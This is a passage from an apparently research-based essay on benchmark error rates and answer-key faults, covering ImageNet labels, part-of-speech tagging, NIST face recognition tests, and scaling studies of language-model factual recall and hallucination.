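The old scoring had also hidden much of the progress between generations of models. From ResNet-50 to ViT-3B, the top-1 error rate fell 56%, from 24.0% to 10.5%, while the multi-label error rate fell 86%, from 15.2% to 2.2%. The multi-label comparison favors ViT-3B, because the panel had reviewed that model's mistakes and added its valid answers to the key, but had not done the same for ResNet-50.

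For the same reason, 2% probably underestimates the true error rate. The panel reviewed only answers that differed from the key, so it could not find images where the model and the key were both wrong in the same way. Volkov and colleagues did look for such images, and their best model had an error rate of 8.6%. But their annotators skipped small background objects, so a model that correctly named one would be marked wrong. The error rate of the best classifiers may be anywhere between 2% and 8.6%.

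In 64% of the 378 remaining mistakes, the model had confused two similar things, often two breeds or species. The panel rated about 40% of the 378 as major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. A slightly better model, Greedy Soups, made 249 mistakes, of which 36% were major. Both models were still more accurate overall than the best human labeller, scoring 97.8% and 98.6% against 97.4% on a shared set of 1,000 images. The human did better than the models on objects but much worse on plants and animals.

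To track major mistakes, Vasudevan and colleagues built ImageNet-Major, a set of 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made such a mistake. They checked each label carefully, so that a future model could in principle get every image right. ViT-3B scored zero by construction, Greedy Soups got 19 right, and a version of CoCa fine-tuned on ImageNet got 42 right. Some of CoCa's advantage comes from the selection, since its mistakes weren't used to choose the images and any such model will tend to do better on them. Still, major mistakes don't appear to set a lower limit on the error rate either.

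It is less clear whether the worst mistakes disappear first as models improve. Vasudevan and colleagues found no sign that they do, but categorised the mistakes of only two models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues wrote a program that sorts errors by severity and ran it on 962 models (*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, 2023). The program sets aside confusions between similar categories and other errors with a recognisable cause, and treats the rest as severe. Severe errors fell faster than errors overall. For man-made objects, the severe share of the remaining errors dropped about three times as fast once multi-label accuracy passed about 93%. Among models with the same accuracy, those trained on more images made somewhat fewer severe errors, while model size made little difference. The program gives each error the mildest explanation that fits, so it undercounts severe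 errors, but it does so for every model.

Guo examined whether images that every model gets wrong are hard or mislabelled. All 66 supervised classifiers in the main analysis got the same 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11%, or 204 images (0.4% of the validation set), showed a single, correctly labelled object.

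Among the images that one ResNet-50 fails, 28% have wrong labels, and this share rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time a stricter filter halves the number of images left. This affects benchmark builders, who often replace a saturated test with the items that current models fail. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct answer in the key. But ImageNet-A has about 10% wrong labels, no more than ImageNet itself. Its builders let models choose among only 200 categories and then had people select clear pictures.

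### Tagging words

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The standard English test uses *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a collection that linguists annotated by hand with 45 tags. The tags separate, for instance, singular from plural nouns and present-tense from past-tense verbs.

In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, Manning (2011) examined why accuracy had stopped improving near 97.3%. He sorted a sample of the remaining errors by cause.

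| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| Word absent from the training data, or never seen there with the right tag | 9% |
| Tagger could plausibly have got it right | 16% |
| Right tag requires a deeper grasp of the sentence or its context | 19.5% |
| Right tag is unclear | 12% |
| Annotators were inconsistent or had no standard | 28% |
| Answer key is simply wrong | 15.5% |

Some tags depend on context. For example, the verb "set" has the same form in the present and the past, so a reader needs the surrounding text to tell which tense is meant in "they set up absurd situations".

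The last three rows account for more than half of the errors, and no improvement in the tagger would reliably fix them. Better learning methods would probably fix mainly the errors in the first two rows, which make up a quarter of the total. Manning concluded that most of the remaining gains would have to come from better definitions of the categories and more consistent annotation. He also thought this approach had limits, because some words don't fit neatly into one of a small number of classes.

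Removing a quarter of a 2.7% error rate would raise accuracy to about 98.0%. NLP-progress, a site that tracks published records, lists a best result of 97.96% from 2018. An archived leaderboard, Papers With Code 2's *Part-Of-Speech Tagging on Penn Treebank*, has one higher entry, at 98.15%. The close match is partly luck, because Manning's sample was so small. But his argument has held up well, since the error rate fell by only about a third when large neural networks replaced the taggers of 2011.

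Recent tests use language models with no special training in tagging. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, report that the best models reach about 97% accuracy on English letters from the late modern period. CLAWS, a conventional tagger, had earlier reached 94.5%. In Arabic, specialised software is still ahead. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) reports part-of-speech accuracy of 96.9% for Gemini 3 and 98.8% for CAMeL Tools, the specialised software.

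Language models make some tagging errors because they don't know the annotators' conventions. In the Arabic study, Gemini 3 got every grammatical feature right on 48.8% of words with instructions alone, and on 86.6% when the prompt also contained ten examples. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored about 90% on 25 English sentences. Many of its errors were arguably correct tags that broke a convention of the answer key. The paper also calls language models effectively flawless at tagging when they have good instructions, but 25 sentences are far too few to establish that.

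### Small errors over a longer output

An accuracy of 97.3% per word sounds close to perfect, but Manning points out that only 56% of sentences came out with every tag right. If each word has an error rate *e* and the errors are independent, the chance that a passage of *n* words contains no error is

(1 − e)^n

With *e* at 2.7% and 21 words per sentence, the formula gives 56% of sentences tagged without error. Manning's lecture slides, *Part-of-speech tagging*, report two more pairs of accuracy figures, 93.69% of words with 26.74% of sentences, and 96.57% of words with 48.27% of sentences. Both pairs fit the formula for sentences of 20 or 21 words.

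| Error rate per word | 20 words, no error | 100 words, no error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 58% | 6% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

To tag every word correctly in 95% of 20-word sentences, a tagger would need an error rate of about 0.26% per word, a tenth of the rate in 2011. The same arithmetic applies to the factual claims in a long chatbot answer.

The formula underestimates the share of fully correct outputs when errors cluster. The Arabic study scored 14 features of each word, and Gemini 3's accuracy on individual features ranged from 94.6% to 99.9%. If errors on different features had been independent, about 81% of words would have had all 14 right. In fact 86.6% did, because a word with one wrong feature was more likely to have others wrong too. Clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer outputs.

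### Are the keys for factual questions cleaner?

Answer keys for factual questions should contain fewer errors than ImageNet's labels. An ImageNet label usually reflects the search term someone used to find the picture, whatever else the picture shows, whereas the writer of a factual question can choose one with a single answer and check that answer against a source. The limited evidence supports this. SimpleQA's developers estimate its error rate at about 3%, while estimates for ImageNet range from 6% to 16%. Northcutt and colleagues found that 1.1% to 3.9% of labels were wrong in three text collections, but those labels record the topic of a newsgroup post or the sentiment of a review, so they are only a loose guide to factual questions.

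A 3% error rate in the answer key can't explain much of the errors language models currently make when answering from memory. It could account for at most about one in nine of gpt-5-thinking-mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA and one in 25 of o4-mini's. For a future model with a measured error rate of 4%, the same key could account for three-quarters of the apparent errors, and someone would have to review them one by one to find out how many were real.

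Two of the problems with ImageNet could also occur in factual tests. SimpleQA's filter for hard questions was mild, but a test made of questions that every current model fails would probably accumulate wrong answers in its key, much as ImageNet-Hard accumulated wrong labels. Errors shared by the training data and the answer key are harder to notice. A false date that appears on many websites, for example, can end up in both. A larger model may be more likely to repeat the date, as larger image classifiers were more likely to repeat wrong labels, and the test would mark this confident error correct.

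## Face recognition: government tests since 2010

An ImageNet classifier must always choose a category, but a face recognition system can report that it found no match. Face recognition tests therefore count wrong identifications separately from failures to identify. Accuracy scores for language models usually don't make this distinction. NIST, which also ran the 2000 Switchboard evaluation, runs the main tests. Developers have no access to the test photographs, so they can't train on them.

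### Missed matches and false matches

NIST tests face recognition software on two tasks. Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, such as a photograph of a traveller and the one in their passport. Identification searches a database for the person in a photograph. In both tasks, the software converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the similarity score is above a threshold that the operator sets.

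A missed match occurs when two photographs of one person score below the threshold, and a false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above it. Raising the threshold prevents some false matches but causes more misses.

Detectives often search without a threshold. The software lists the most similar faces for someone to review, so it returns candidates even if the person in the search photograph isn't in the database. *NIST Symposium*, a set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, gives an example using a database of 12 million mugshots and a photograph of Mei Ngan, one of the presenters. When the search photograph showed her sister, ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, with weak scores. A suitable threshold would have removed these wrong suggestions and left the lists empty.

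An office that checks thousands of licence applications a day can't review every list of candidates, so it needs a minimum score for matches, and a strict threshold loses many correct ones. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) measured this loss on a database of 12 million people. With no threshold, Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When NIST set the threshold to allow a false match in only one of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the database, the same algorithm missed 15.8%. In almost all of the added failures, the right person was still at the top of the list but scored below the threshold.

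Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, found that the two best algorithms now missed 3–5% at that limit, while all the other leading algorithms missed more than 8%. The two best algorithms' miss rates stayed fairly level until NIST cut the permitted false matches to about one in 400 searches, and then rose steeply.

A language model can similarly either answer or abstain. A false match resembles a confident factual error, and an empty list resembles "I don't know". Searching for someone who isn't in the database is like asking a model for a birthday that never appeared in its training text. Grother and colleagues explain that a low score doesn't establish that two faces belong to different people, because a poor photograph of the same person also scores low. However, a face recognition operator can set the threshold directly and measure both error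 rates, while how often a language model abstains depends on its training and instructions.

In tests with a threshold, NIST fixes the false-match rate and reports the miss rate. A falling miss rate therefore means that an algorithm finds more people at the same false-match rate, as if a language model answered more questions correctly while its overall error rate stayed at, say, 1%.

### From 5% to 0.06%

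NIST (2018) reports that 5% of searches failed in its 2010 tests, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The drop from 2014 to 2018 is unusually good evidence because NIST rebuilt the 2014 test and ran the new algorithms on the same photographs of 1.6 million people. With no threshold, the lowest miss rate fell from 4.1% to 0.23%, a factor of 18. With false matches limited to one in 1,000 searches, it fell from 9.7% to 1.6%, a factor of six.

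Progress before that had been slow. Between 2010 and 2013, NEC, a Japanese company that often led the tests, cut its misses by about 30%, and other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. As in speech recognition, a new method then sped up progress. Developers replaced their older methods with deep convolutional networks, which had also transformed image classification. The training data also grew, from photos of about 10,000 people in early research on these networks to photos of about 10 million. Developers don't disclose what data they used for the algorithms they submit, so NIST's results don't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods.

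Later figures come from different photographs. In 2018 NIST introduced a larger collection, on which the same algorithms missed about twice as many people at most thresholds. In March 2020 NIST removed images that didn't belong in the test, including side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the person. This lowered every algorithm's miss rate. The 2018 report had already listed a corrected rate of 0.27% beside Microsoft's 0.45%, so a fault in the test may have caused about two-fifths of those misses.

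The most consistent series for recent years comes from NEC's announcements of its NIST results on 12 million mugshots. NEC reported miss rates of 0.22% (NEC, 2021), 0.12% (NEC, 2024) and 0.07% (NEC, 2025), each time with false matches in 0.3% of searches for people who weren't in the database. NEC (2026) gives 0.06%, from a NIST report of February 2026.

| Date | People in database | False-match limit | Lowest or leading miss rate |
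|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 1.6 million | none | 4.1% |
| June 2018 | 1.6 million, same photographs | none | 0.23% |
| June 2018 | 12 million, new photographs | none | 0.45% |
| June 2018 | 12 million | 0.1% | 10.7% |
| August 2021 | 12 million | 0.3% | 0.22% |
| January 2024 | 12 million | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| March 2025 | 12 million | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| February 2026 | 12 million | not stated | 0.06% |

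The apparent drop from 10.7% to 0.22% comes largely from the looser limit, since the best algorithms of early 2021 still missed 3–5% at the stricter one. From 2021 to 2025 the limit and the database size stayed the same, and NEC's miss rate fell by roughly a quarter a year.

The last step is harder to interpret. NIST closed its tests from July to September 2025 to install new computers and datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, so the 2026 figure may not continue the same series. The number of misses is also small. If NIST still uses the 154,000 searches of 2018, 0.07% is about 108 misses and 0.06% is about 92.

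These are also results for the best systems. In March 2026 a first-time entrant's algorithm missed 1.08% of matches between border photographs in the verification test and ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

### A plateau on mugshots

Brendan Klare, a scientist at the face recognition company ROC, reached a less encouraging result for one-to-one verification in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a review he presented at a NIST conference in April 2025. Klare used the public results to compare the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones.

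| Photographs | Change in error rate over three years |
|---|---|
| Mugshots | largely unchanged |
| Border photographs against those from traveller kiosks | about 1.3 times lower |
| Visa photographs against border photographs | about 1.5 times lower |
| Faces turned more than 45 degrees | more than 3 times lower |

According to Klare, vendors' error rates fell exponentially from 2017 to 2022 but have fallen only linearly since 2023. Klare has a commercial interest in concluding that dozens of vendors now offer top accuracy, because that encourages buyers to compare cost and customer support rather than accuracy. But the figures come from NIST, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

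Klare wasn't sure what caused the remaining mugshot errors, but suggested identical twins, lookalikes, poor photographs and errors in the identity records. The test's threshold might also be too low to reveal further progress.

Twins probably explain little of this plateau. They cause false matches, whereas the verification test measures misses. Twins could raise the miss rate indirectly by forcing a higher match threshold, but almost nobody has more than one twin. If NIST pairs different people at random, twins will therefore turn up far less often than the one false match per 100,000 or 1 million comparisons that the test allows.

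Twins affect database searches because each search compares a photograph with everyone in the database, including any twin. People recorded under two identities have a similar effect, since the test counts a correct match to the second record as false. In the 2021 report, NIST ran 331,201 searches for people who were supposedly not in the database. A limit of one false match per 1,000 searches allows 331 false matches, and a few hundred twins and duplicate records would be enough to reach that number. Grother and colleagues list both among the reasons why misses rise steeply at strict limits.

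Poor photographs and ageing lead directly to misses. In 2018, Microsoft's algorithm missed 0.32% of people when the photographs were up to two years apart and 1.6% when they were up to 18 years apart. Grother and colleagues call the effect of ageing essentially unavoidable, but it is smaller for better algorithms. The most accurate ones made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones did after four. Ageing alone therefore doesn't set a fixed floor on the error rate, though photographs that show too little of the face might.

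Wrong records could account for many of the remaining misses on mugshots. If a clerk files two people's photographs under one name, an algorithm that correctly finds no match is scored as having missed one. In 2018 the best algorithm failed to place the right person among its top 50 candidates in 0.06% of searches, which Grother and colleagues considered close to the rate of clerical mislabelling. NEC's latest miss rate is also 0.06%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2018 search used several photographs of many people and NIST has since removed faulty images. Klare proposed that NIST examine the remaining failures and share its findings with vendors, and asked how often the leading algorithms fail on the same comparisons. On ImageNet, most of the images that every classifier got wrong were mislabelled.

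There is good evidence that the threshold matters. Allowing false matches in 0.3% of searches of 12 million people means allowing only about one per 4 billion comparisons, a limit thousands of times stricter than the verification test's. At this setting, mugshot searches kept improving during the years of the plateau, as NEC's results show. Klare noticed the same contrast and recommended limits of one false match in 10 million or 100 million comparisons for verification, although these would need far more test data.

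The mugshot plateau probably results from both the lenient threshold and faulty data. At a lenient threshold, algorithms match ordinary pairs of photographs easily, so the remaining misses are mostly mislabelled pairs and unusable photographs, which better algorithms can't reduce much. At a stricter threshold, algorithms also miss difficult but valid pairs, on which they can still improve. The plateau therefore looks more like the limit of one test than the end of progress in face recognition, though nobody can confirm this without examining the failures.

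### Harder photographs

Paravision (2025), another vendor, published its NIST results for two successive versions of its software. They also show very different rates of improvement.

| Photographs compared | Task | Older version | Newer version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and border | verification | 0.19% | 0.16% | 16% |
| Two at the border | verification | 0.41% | 0.34% | 17% |
| Border and kiosk | verification | 4.03% | 3.75% | 7% |
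| Visa and border | search | 0.26% | 0.22% | 15% |
| Border, at least 10 years apart | search | 5.83% | 4.50% | 23% |
| Mugshot and full side view | search | 43.1% | 14.4% | 67% |

Accuracy improved most on side views. According to Klare, several algorithms now rank the right person first in about 95% of side-view searches of 1.6 million people. Their failure rate of about 5% is roughly what the best systems had on frontal photographs in 2010.

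However, a high error rate doesn't guarantee fast progress. Kiosk photographs produced about ten times as many errors as border photographs, but accuracy on them improved more slowly. In the 2021 report, even the more accurate algorithms often failed in more than 20% of kiosk searches, because the camera had cut off part of the face or the person was looking down. An algorithm can learn to use the many features still visible in a side view, but it can't recover features missing from a cropped photograph.

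Other border results have continued to improve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported in August that its errors in searches of visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This is one vendor's progress and may not have lowered the best error rate achieved by any vendor, but it doesn't suggest that error rates in general have reached a floor.

Twins set a clearer limit on reducing false matches. A photograph of one twin very often matches the other even at a strict threshold, and Grother (2024), in *Face Recognition*, still listed twins as an unsolved problem. Klare suspects that algorithms may never separate identical twins from their faces alone. Iris scans can tell twins apart, so this limit is specific to face photographs.

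An average false-match rate can also hide large differences between demographic groups. According to Grother and colleagues, false-match rates can vary between groups by a factor of 1,000, while miss rates vary by a factor of about three. False matches tend to be more common for women, older people, and people from East Asia, South Asia and Africa. Developers can reduce these differences with more varied training data, so they don't set a minimum error rate in the way that identical twins may.

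Face recognition misses are still falling for side views, many border photographs and strict searches of mugshots. But progress has nearly stopped on mugshots in the verification test, and some false matches may be unavoidable when a system has only a photograph of the face.

Klare thinks the best practical result for a photograph too poor for any algorithm to match is often to flag and reject it. One question in the review is whether NIST should remove such images from its tests or credit vendors for flagging them. Language model developers face the same decision when they choose how to score the answer "I don't know".

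## Controlled experiments on size, data and errors

As training sets for speech, image and face recognition grew, methods and tests also changed, so past error rates don't isolate the effect of scale. To measure that effect, researchers train series of models that differ only in size or in the amount of training data. Some of these experiments count false statements directly.

### Learning curves in four fields

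A few early studies measured how error on a single task falls with more data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured this for translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time at the Chinese company Baidu. They cut each training set into portions, each roughly twice the size of the last, and looked for the model size that worked best on each portion. Then they measured errors on data held back from training. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

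| Task | What they measured | Exponent | Reduction per tenfold data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters | loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification | top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% |

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but real models improved much more slowly with extra data. Better network designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper.

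The exponents don't transfer reliably to other systems. With an exponent of 0.299, Microsoft's nearly sevenfold increase in telephone speech data would have removed about 43% of the errors, but it removed only between a seventh and a quarter. Microsoft used a different network and measured errors by word instead of by character, and faults in the reference transcripts probably hid some of the gain.

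Hestness and colleagues sketched the curve of error against training data in three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing, and their image classifiers stayed near that level below about 25 pictures per category. Error then falls along a power law. Finally it levels off at an irreducible error, caused by mislabelled examples and real uncertainty in the data. None of their four applications reached this region. They confirmed it only on toy problems, so the floor was a reasonable assumption for real tasks.

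Some of the curves flattened, but for other reasons. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a much larger model kept improving. On the largest training sets, some text models had higher error than expected from the power law, and retuning the training settings removed most of the gap.

### Why lower loss need not mean fewer falsehoods

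The two text-prediction curves show loss, which is averaged over every word in the text. Suppose that one word in 1,000 states a rare fact, such as a minor poet's birth year, and that a model's loss averages 3 bits across all words and 10 bits on these. If the model learned all of those facts perfectly, its average loss would fall only from 3.00 to 2.99 bits. It could get the same reduction by predicting common phrases slightly better, without learning any rare facts.

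Loss can also fall while a model still usually gives the wrong answer. If a model raises the probability of the right birthday from 1% to 30%, its loss on that date falls from 6.6 bits to 1.7. But it will still usually answer wrongly if it gives another date a probability of 40%.

For these reasons, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, sum the loss only over the words that carry a fact. For example, in a sentence about someone who received guidance from the faculty at MIT, they count only the name of the university. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that scaling has improved average performance but that failures on rare knowledge persist.

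### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in the training data. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

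The count is rough. Of the 300 matched documents the team read, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. People who had the source text in front of them did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder.

To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data, but changed little on questions with few, most of which the first model had also got wrong.

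Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in BLOOM's size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, though the paper's introduction gives a figure of 10^15. This is a very long extrapolation, since the BLOOM models span a factor of about 300 in size and 10^18 parameters is more than 5 million times the size of the largest. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

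Two studies from 2026 test the same relationship on newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 references against databases. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

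quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation. According to its coefficients, a model ten times larger does as well on a given topic as the smaller model does on one with about 1,600 times as many publications.

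The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 listed works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, although the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Either figure is tens of thousands of times smaller than the older estimate of 10^18. The new estimate suggests that nobody should rely on the older one, although it doesn't refute it directly because the tasks and targets differ.

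The errors changed with size too. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same 1971 book with different publication years. Larger models more often named a real paper but got a detail wrong. The researchers prompted the models for a list with no commentary, so the models had little opportunity to indicate that they couldn't name ten real papers on a topic. Smith also co-founded the service that checked the references, though the other four researchers tested its reliability without him.

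In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to test 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy overall. The gain was about 30 points on questions of medium difficulty, but only about 7 on the easiest, which most models already answered correctly, and 2 on the most obscure.

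Part of this regularity comes from how Li chose the questions. He sorted them by which of six models of increasing strength could answer them, and dropped about 15% because a stronger model had failed where a weaker one had succeeded. Removing those questions makes size look like a better predictor than it would be on an unfiltered set.

The selection is less of a problem for his other main result. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models were not significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size, with an estimated gain of 0.13 points a month. If factual recall had improved as quickly as reasoning at a fixed size, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. Better training methods have therefore let small models reason better without giving them many more facts, as one would expect if facts take up space in a model.

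Both studies support Kandpal and colleagues' conclusion that size and frequency matter. Li adds that a fact's own frequency matters more than the fame of its subject. For well-known entities, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time, because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't mention when it opened. Models also gave many false years, with error rates of 37–47%, compared with under 1% for capital cities. Li says this is because any four-digit number looks plausible.

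### How many facts fit in a model

Knowing how much a model can store would help test whether it misses rare facts because it has run out of room. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with randomly chosen birthdays, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. Since they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained, they could calculate how much of it a model had stored.

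Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. None stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Network design had little effect on capacity at 1,000 exposures.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter using random data instead of biographies. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cautions that such figures describe particular dataset sizes and don't establish how capacity changes with the amount of data.

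They are still good enough for a rough estimate. In the fictional biographies, a birthday takes about 16 bits, because there are 67,200 possible dates and 2^16 is 65,536. A university chosen from a list of 300 takes about 8 bits. All six facts about a person, including gender, take 47.6 bits, or about 8 bits per fact. A model with 100 billion parameters that stores 2 bits per parameter can hold 200 billion bits, enough for about 25 billion facts.

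| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts in a 100-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Random data | 3.6 | 45 billion |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 25 billion |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 13 billion |
| 1,000 exposures, mixed with junk text | 0.77 | 10 billion |
| 100 exposures, mixed with junk text | 0.05 | 0.6 billion |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which seven-eighths of the training text was junk. With the junk included, the model stored 20 times less information from facts seen 100 times, but the loss was much smaller for facts seen 1,000 times. Most of the loss disappeared when Allen-Zhu and Li put a marker in front of the useful text, much as a website's name might identify a reliable source. Developers can therefore make rare facts easier to learn without enlarging the model.

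These totals are upper estimates. They extend results from models with at most half a billion parameters, and real models also need parameters for grammar, reasoning and other abilities. Lu and colleagues, cited by Li, estimate a much lower capacity. By their estimate, memorising all the facts in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

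Even so, 200 billion bits would be enough for about 12 billion birthdays, more than one for every living person. A large model that gets someone's birthday wrong may therefore have room for the date but have seen it too rarely, or never, in training. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) finds that learning can begin abruptly as the model grows or as fact-rich text becomes a larger share of its training data. The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact follows a power law in model size.

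A model may also be unable to use a fact it has stored. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on only one wording of each biography could memorise the text but answer almost no questions about it.

### Training on a knowledge graph

Falsehoods in ordinary models are hard to count because nobody knows exactly which facts their training text contained. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by training models only on facts from a database. Each entry had three parts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and a song title. The team trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on about 1%, 10% or all of the database. The smallest portion had more than 6 million entries.

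To test a model, the researchers gave it the first two parts of an entry and had it supply the third. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched no entry for that pair. They tested both facts from the training set and facts they had held back.

When the number of facts was fixed, larger models and longer training led to fewer hallucinations. Most models needed at least 20 passes through the data to approach their lowest rate, whereas developers normally train on most text only once or a few times. After up to 200 passes through the smallest data set, the largest model still gave false answers for about 5% of the facts it had seen. Reaching 5% or less required a model about ten times larger than is usually recommended for that much data.

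Some of that 5% came from how the model chose its answers. Hron and colleagues had it pick at random according to the probabilities it assigned. When it always gave its most likely answer, the rate fell to about 1.5%, but it then listed fewer of the valid answers where there were several, such as the tracks on an album.

Every model had an error rate of at least 50% on facts held back from training. Most of these facts can't be worked out from other facts, and the models had never learned to decline a question. Very long training made these errors more common. The hallucination rates of two medium-sized models also rose at one stage without a matching rise in their training loss, so loss was an imperfect guide to hallucination.

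With the model's size and the number of passes fixed, more data increased hallucination rates, which were higher on the 10% portion of the database than on the 1% portion. Hestness and colleagues found the opposite because their data was different. Additional ordinary text repeats many facts and patterns that a model has already seen, which helps it learn them, whereas each new database entry added something unrelated that the model had to memorise separately.

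However, a higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot anything. A model with room for 5 million facts can get every fact right in a set of 5 million but at most half of a set of 10 million, even if it remembers just as many. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) argues from theory that when memory per fact is too small, a model must make some errors even on facts it has seen, but that extra facts need not harm an ideal learner. They can harm a real one if the facts interfere with each other.

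Developers usually enlarge models and training data together, so in practice these two effects work against each other. Whether the error rate falls depends on whether the extra data mostly repeat known facts or add new ones, and on which facts people ask about.

Hron and colleagues also trained separate detectors to spot the false answers. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were harder to detect. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives a possible explanation. It proves that when a program has too little memory for a set of random facts, its best strategy is to assign the same high confidence to all of the facts and to some false statements. No confidence threshold can then reject those false statements without also rejecting every fact.

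The experiment is limited because its models were tiny by current standards and its database contained no repetition. It also covered only facts that appeared word for word, with no false versions mixed in, so it provides little evidence about errors that models copy from the web.

### Facts that models store but can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that rare facts are simply missing from models. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring storage and recall separately. In the storage test, a model received the original article up to the point where the fact appears and had to continue the text or answer a question. In the recall test, it had to answer four questions without the article, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model might have to say where the band Oasis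 played its first show, and also which band first played at that club.

The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test. But they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered immediately. This fell to 11–12% when they could first work through intermediate steps, which developers call thinking.

The main problem with rare facts was recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could immediately recall 63% from the least-visited pages and 85% from the most-visited.

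Larger size mostly improved storage. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%. The share it had stored but couldn't recall grew, reaching as much as 40% when the model answered without thinking first. This share grew partly because the larger model had stored more facts that it could then fail to recall, but larger size did not fix recall.

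The gap depends on how storage and recall are defined. A model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either of two tasks, but passed the recall test only if it could answer all four questions. The original article may also have helped it guess. Even facts on unpopular Wikipedia pages are fairly prominent compared with those in Li's hardest questions, such as the research field of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations. The results therefore revise Kandpal and colleagues' conclusion for facts on Wikipedia, where the best models now mostly need better recall. Models may still lack more obscure facts altogether.

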